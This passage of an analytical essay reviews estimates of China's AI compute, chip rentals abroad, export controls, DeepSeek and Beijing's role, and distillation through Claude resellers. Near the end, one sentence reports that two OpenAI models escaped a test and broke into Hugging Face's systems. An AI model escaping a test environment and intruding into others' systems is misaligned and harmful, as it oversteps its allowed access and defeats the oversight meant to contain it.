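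His last step was to allow for chips in transit, in reserve, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. He assumed that 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55) + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

### Why the match proves little

Corvino took the 20% from conversations and the range people commonly propose. He considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. His figure matches Zakaria's only because he chose the middle of that wide range. Corvino admitted that the sensitivity was "dire" and that he and Zakaria might both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

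Published figures don't settle the percentage. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a Chinese state research centre that found utilisation below 5% in privately held servers, but that figure was for ordinary processors. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, gives the average occupancy of the country's computing facilities as 71.4%. Occupancy is the share of rack space in use, and a chip in a rack may still be idle.

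Corvino also seems to have counted idle chips twice. His 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips between runs. By his figures, about 271,000 chips are working at an average moment, 237,000 on inference and about 34,000 on training. If those make up 20% of the fleet, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half his estimate of 2.8 million. For his estimate to be right, fewer than 10% of China's chips would have to be working.

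Corvino described his total as China's stock of chips, while Zakaria's includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without these, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million, and Corvino's method gives the same figure only at about 31% utilisation. Some of the services Corvino counted probably run on rented chips, so one could include rented chips in both totals. But then 20% utilisation looks too low, since customers have little reason to rent chips and leave most of them idle.

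The two articles make it unlikely that China has only a few hundred thousand H100e, or as many as tens of millions. Zakaria was confident that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude but said he would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that.

### A twentieth or a seventh of the world's compute

Zakaria compared his total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, which gives China about 14%. But in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought legally. Zakaria's figures for the same chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6%. The rest of his 14% comes from smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. His share is closer to what Chinese companies can use now, but if Washington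 stopped the smuggling and renting, China could rely only on a share closer to Epoch AI's.

A comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that official Chinese figures use 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 delivers about one petaflop. If the speech's figure does too, China had roughly 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside the country. This supports his count only slightly better than Corvino's article does. The official total may leave out smuggled chips, and the research company IDC had projected only about 1.04 million petaflops for the same date.

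By October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated China's compute at 4.6 million H100e and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Corvino's three earlier scenarios for the end of 2026 were about 5 million if inference demand doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. The Institute's figure is just below the lowest of these. Corvino based his scenarios on growth in tokens, implicitly assuming that the compute needed per token would stay the same.

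### How much China rents

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The low figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. The high figure is all the compute left for commercial rent after subtracting the chips that American AI labs use, so it is an upper limit on what China could rent, not evidence of what it does rent. King thought the true number was probably near the low end. Zakaria's figure of 1 million is compatible with that, and the Institute for Progress also estimated about 1 million for 2026.

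In Zakaria's spring figures, rentals make up 36% of China's compute, which is closer to a third than to the two-fifths Schneider cited in November. Schneider may have been rounding up or using a newer estimate, but he gave no calculation. Zakaria's range for rentals gives a share between 25% and 50%, while the Institute's October figures imply 22%. Some of the million in Zakaria's estimate is in American data centres, which the November rule does not cover, so the rule could not cut off the whole two-fifths even if it were perfectly enforced.

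### Training on rented chips

Zakaria wrote that Chinese companies probably could not use rented compute for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed in the comments, writing that latency between China and a foreign data centre would not prevent training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

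The reader was right that latency matters a great deal during training, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. But those chips are normally in the same data centre, and a lab in Beijing can send its code and data there, monitor the run and copy the finished model home. Latency would be a serious problem if a lab tried to spread one run across many distant data centres. Zakaria may have meant that the rented million could not work as a single machine, but no lab needs it to. The Carnegie Endowment described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. In theory, these chips could supply in a little over three days the computing hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its model.

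The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance were already using data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, and TechSpot reported that Chinese companies increasingly ran the finished models on domestic chips. People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train abroad and run inference at home. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard much the same at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, and reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that China's most advanced training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware accessed through foreign partners.

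The best-known case is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its benchmark scores were close to those of the latest American systems. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a restricted Blackwell chip, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) covered a separate accusation that Moonshot had copied from an American model.

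Kratsios's "likely" leaves room for doubt about how the Thai chips were used. His accusation also combined buying the servers, which would have broken US rules, with renting time on chips abroad, which was generally legal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began reviewing foreign rentals a few days later. Even without Kimi K3, the evidence from Alibaba and ByteDance is enough to reject Zakaria's claim. His mistake also weakened his argument, because rentals that can train leading models are a bigger gap in the controls than he suggested.

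### The know-your-customer proposal

Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. So he wants a know-your-customer rule, which would make cloud companies identify who is using their chips. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024. Many of the chips in Southeast Asia belong to smaller cloud companies based outside the US, so he would also make Nvidia tell the government who uses those chips. He thinks the information is worth having even if Washington lets the rentals continue, and he wants lawyers to find ways to collect it that protect customers' privacy.

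It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. Stanciuc noted that its authority was built around the movement of physical goods and might not cover cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by treating remote access as an export. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but in August it was still before the Senate.

The proposal is sound whether or not 2.8 million is the right total, because the argument for it is that Washington knows too little about China's computing power. It would do less about smuggling, which is harder to estimate. Zakaria's high estimate for smuggling is seven times his low one, compared with three times for rentals. Because Chinese companies can rent through foreign shell companies, cloud providers would have to check who ultimately owns each customer. They would also have to report how much compute each customer uses, so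 that Washington could work out how much China rents.

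## Chinese AI labs, Beijing's role and US policy beyond chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Many people concluded that US chip controls had failed, but Heim and Huang disagreed in *DeepSeek*, a guest post on ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's index lists the post under Schneider's name, but he added only a bracketed reminder that Chinese companies could still use Western cloud services.

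Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argued that it was too early to judge the controls. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model behind R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. For DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 was about as good as an H100. Washington did not restrict it until October 2023, so the shortage would appear later, when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. Heim and Huang also argued that more efficient training did not make chips less valuable, because the efficiency gains that let a small lab match an older model also let a company with far more chips build a better one.

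They expected the controls to hurt most after training, because AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to run models. This prediction was testable, and it has held up well. When DeepSeek released its next big model, V4, in April 2026, it told customers that a shortage of high-end chips limited how much use the larger version could handle. It expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped more of its new Ascend 950 systems.

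### Did Beijing's favour harm DeepSeek?

In *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens* (February 2025), the pseudonymous contributor Code Smith considered what would happen if DeepSeek became a "national champion", a company the Chinese state backs as a symbol of its industry. In July 2026 ChinaTalk said that this status was "strangling" DeepSeek, as it had predicted. It blamed the status for the loss of researchers and for directives to rely less on Nvidia.

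Smith was more cautious, calling the article speculative and the evidence of state involvement flimsy. Smith wrote that state backing might bring DeepSeek money, computing power and government contracts, but also political study sessions, interference in research and complacency. As precedents, Smith cited Lenovo, which had innovated less as its government sales grew, and Huawei, which had accepted state support and kept its own research priorities. Smith discussed the poaching of staff separately, as a result of DeepSeek's fame.

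Schneider made his own forecasts around the same time, in a conversation with the investor Kevin Xu published as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. He expected rival labs to lure researchers away with money, and thought a large cloud company might offer DeepSeek ten times its existing compute. He considered Party meetings a minor nuisance. He worried more that Beijing would restrict open releases once a model on a laptop could hack a city's hospitals. Xu guessed that DeepSeek could keep its structure for another year or two.

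Irene Zhang's *DeepSeek V4* (ChinaTalk, 2026) draws largely on the work of Chinese journalists. Insiders told the news site 36Kr that DeepSeek had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting to different chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. Moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips also delayed V4. Zhang wrote that DeepSeek, more than any other lab, was expected to prove that Chinese chips worked, while others used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. She thought this expectation had probably led to the failed run.

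The pressure over chips is the best support for ChinaTalk's claim. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei chips, "reportedly at Beijing's direction". Smith had warned of state interference in research, though not in this form, and had even suggested that officials might help DeepSeek get round the chip controls. But DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and it had its own reasons to prepare to use Huawei's. A Chinese blogger whom Zhang translated attributed the move to the shortage of computing power, not to patriotism.

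Money explains the departures better than politics does. Xiaomi had already hired one of V3's developers by February 2025, when DeepSeek had been famous for only a few weeks. Others later left for Tencent, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Zhang herself blamed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for neither building a profitable business nor joining forces with a large cloud company. According to 36Kr, Liang turned down an investor that wanted a 20% stake. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that DeepSeek had enough cash but needed outside investment to keep researchers from joining labs with higher valuations. 36Kr's sources said DeepSeek was short of cash as well.

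It is also unclear how badly the departures hurt. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that the number of people credited on DeepSeek's main papers had grown from 223 to 356 in a year, and that the group had become more cited and better credentialed. That count includes everyone who has ever worked on the papers, so it can rise even while important people leave. Still, CFR considered V4 probably the strongest Chinese model, though only narrowly. The same month that ChinaTalk described DeepSeek as strangled, Schneider told Mallaby that Liang was raising billions for a small science lab with no business plan, and Schneider did not rule out its success. Official pressure probably delayed DeepSeek somewhat, but the evidence does not show that it caused the company to lose its researchers.

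### How far behind are the Chinese labs?

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a discussion from a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20%, which is ChinaTalk's most quoted figure on this question, and called that very optimistic. He estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times as much compute, and said American labs could spend much of theirs on research, while his team used most of its own to meet existing commitments. EqualOcean (2026) reported that Lin left Qwen in March.

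ChinaTalk's July roundup cited Lin's answer as evidence that China's top AI leaders were pessimistic. It left out Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher and former OpenAI employee, who called the probability "quite high". Yao argued that Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others have shown is possible, and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. He said that to lead, they would also need advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), business customers willing to pay for software, and more people ready to take risks on unproven ideas. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, was closer to Lin. He warned that success with open models might hide a widening gap, because most American models are closed.

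By July 2026, Schneider thought the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. In April, DeepSeek had estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models. Zhang's article suggested that the real gap was larger and that Chinese models would probably fall "further and further behind", because American labs were moving to newer Nvidia chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Schneider told Mallaby that the Chinese labs were five or six months behind, down from nine to twelve two months earlier.

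So ChinaTalk's April forecast had not come true by then. Compute may still matter despite that, because Moonshot may well have used restricted Nvidia chips for K3. Public tests also leave out anything American labs have not released. A gap of five or six months is consistent with both Yao's description of fast followers and Lin's doubts about whether they can lead.

Chinese open models have also spread widely. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that they seemed to be overtaking American open models in downstream use, though nobody can measure this fully because users run the models on their own machines. Schneider doubts that this gives Beijing much influence, because a company can replace a downloaded model whenever a better one appears, whereas a country that builds its phone network with Huawei equipment is stuck with it for years. He also expects China to need its scarce chips at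 home, leaving few to offer abroad with the models.

He told Mallaby that Chinese labs first gave their models away because nobody would have tried them otherwise. But giving them away doesn't pay. In an analysis that Zhang quotes, Schneider and Nick Corvino wrote that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. They noted that some Chinese labs were already closing their models and doubted that Beijing would spend billions to keep them open.

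### Learning from Claude

Chinese labs can also improve their models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", using tens of thousands of accounts. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Zilan Qian (2026) found a much larger market behind those accounts. Anthropic does not offer its model Claude in China, but resellers pass Chinese users' requests to Claude through servers abroad, often for about a tenth of the official price. Their customers include students, professors and programmers as well as companies.

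The resellers can record every question and answer. These records would be valuable for training, especially when they show a programmer working through a real problem and confirming the solution. Some Chinese developers told Qian that selling the logs was the real business and that cheap access was just a way to attract customers. ChinaTalk's July roundup stated as fact that Chinese developers train models on the conversations, but Qian wrote that systematic collection and sale "remains unverified". Collections of Claude's answers circulate openly online, often without a stated source.

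Some labs that buy logs from resellers may be training on a weaker model's mistakes. Qian cites an audit by the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute, which found resellers secretly substituting other models. One service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored about 84%.

When Mallaby objected that American companies distil each other's models too, Schneider joked that his brother could take $20 from his wallet but a stranger on the subway could not. He listed sanctions, lawsuits and a ban on doing business with companies such as Moonshot as possible responses. These could reduce a lab's American income, but they would do little about thousands of small resellers. Qian's findings suggest that people may also try to evade Zakaria's know-your-customer proposal, because each new identity check on Claude accounts has created a new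 trade in evading it. But a company renting thousands of chips would probably find it harder to hide than someone with a single account.

### Who directs Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have to file AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these filings made up to November 2025 and found that private companies dominated. Of the state-owned telecoms giants, China Mobile had developed only three models and China Telecom only five. Most leading companies were building products for particular markets, such as shopping or entertainment, rather than competing to build the most powerful general model.

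Qian concluded that China has a hybrid system, despite the headline's phrase "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Local governments compete for AI companies with subsidies. Shanghai's Xuhui district pays up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) for a filing, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models. Five provinces and cities account for more than 80% of the activity. Some companies may be filing mainly to collect the money.

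The registry leaves out military and internal corporate systems, and it cannot reveal informal pressure. Officials could have pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei without leaving any trace in the filings. Qian's findings are therefore compatible with Zhang's. Beijing did not plan DeepSeek's success, but it may have made demands once DeepSeek became useful to it. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* likewise thought that the government preferred spreading AI through the economy to backing "handpicked AGI champions". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

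### What Beijing believes

The forum was about a study session on AI that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held on 25 April 2025. An anonymous analyst for ChinaTalk found the official account turgid but worth reading closely, because Xi Jinping rarely speaks directly about AI. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted better Chinese chips and software and more use of AI in science. He also spoke of AI's risks and called for new laws and monitoring.

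In July 2026 Schneider told Mallaby that Chinese leaders "still don't really believe it", meaning that they see AI as an ordinary technology that promises growth, much as he thought the Trump administration had until that spring. From 2018 to 2025, he said, Beijing mostly left the labs alone as long as their models avoided subjects like Tiananmen. He saw a little more attention in 2026, citing a Politburo session on AGI that year. He was probably thinking of the 2025 session, since CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) shows that the one in January 2026 was about "future industries" more broadly.

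Xi gave a speech on AI a few days before the interview. Schneider said Xi praised openness as good for humanity and for China's role in the world, but also wanted AI to be safe and controllable. Xi quoted a court debate from 81 BC about state control of salt and iron, which Schneider took as a hint that policy could change with circumstances.

Schneider's claim combines two beliefs: that AI will transform society, and that it may become too dangerous to release freely. Xi seems to hold the first, at least about the economy. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) quotes him saying that AI was "profoundly changing the way humans produce and live". He had also mentioned risks in 2025, so his July warnings were not a change of mind. But Schneider is probably right that Xi does not hold the second belief, because a leader who feared that the next open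 model could cripple his own country's hospitals would hardly have encouraged more open releases.

Schneider acknowledged that speeches might not reveal much about what Beijing would do after a shock. He said that even someone who had read every email in the White House would not have predicted how quickly the administration changed course in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could hack. That July, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Schneider expected Beijing to be alarmed if a Chinese model did something similar in China. He gave a 30% chance that better safety methods would prevent such incidents, and thought the Chinese state would respond if they did not.

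He therefore advised Washington to be patient about a deal with Beijing on open models, because negotiations are much easier when both sides see the same problem. Waiting is risky because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. On hacking, Schneider answered that America's lead would let it find and fix weaknesses first, and that attackers would need more and more chips. When Mallaby pointed out that nobody can patch people against a biological weapon, Schneider said he did not have a good answer.

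### Talent, power, allies and memory

Schneider also wants the US to strengthen its own research. According to TBPN Digest's *Jordan Schneider on ChinaTalk* (2025), an automated summary of an interview, he said that young engineers like DeepSeek's would once have gone to American universities, but that higher Chinese wages, anti-Asian sentiment and Covid travel restrictions had kept them at home. That is an argument for attracting and keeping foreign students. The Hoover Institution found that most of the DeepSeek researchers who trained in the US went back to China. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a study of DeepSeek's staff will include few of the people who stayed in America and so can't show how many do.

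ChinaTalk's *Monthly Content Roundup* summarises Schneider's attack on the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. He was most concerned about a directorate that helps turn research into usable technology, and suggested cutting wasteful defence programmes instead.

The same roundup describes work by Lily Ottinger and Caleb Harding on the shortage of power transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage buildings can use. The shortage is an obstacle to building data centres in the United States, where factories meet only about 20% of demand. Ottinger and Harding considered subsidies for manufacturers, standard designs, more domestic steel and a national reserve. In February 2026 Zakaria calculated that a dollar bought about 24 billion calculations a second in an American data centre and 14 billion in a Chinese one,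 and that electricity was a tiny part of the cost. If so, cheap Chinese power matters less than how quickly American data centres can connect to the grid.

Schneider's ideas about allies are less consistent. Mallaby suggested that Europeans wanted Chinese models as a hedge after Washington abruptly restricted Claude Fable 5. Schneider replied that countries that distrust America should build their own models rather than trust China, though he admitted that American salaries would lure away their best engineers. Washington could reduce that distrust by giving allies predictable access. But in 2024 Schneider wanted to force Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to comply with US chip rules, and more such coercion would give allies another reason to look for alternatives.

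Zakaria instead wants Washington to loosen its approach, and proposes buying ordinary Chinese memory, or DRAM. ChinaTalk anticipated the objection that this would be a security risk. Zakaria argues that the purchases would reduce a greater risk by keeping Chinese factories too busy to make as much AI memory. American buyers would also get more supply and lower prices.

The proposal works only while Chinese factories have limited capacity. American orders would eventually give companies such as CXMT money to expand, and much of what they learned from making DRAM would help them make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. The proposal would therefore need strict controls on chipmaking machines to stop that expansion. Even then, Beijing could tell memory makers to prioritize memory for AI chips over more profitable American orders, much as it reportedly steered DeepSeek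 towards Huawei.
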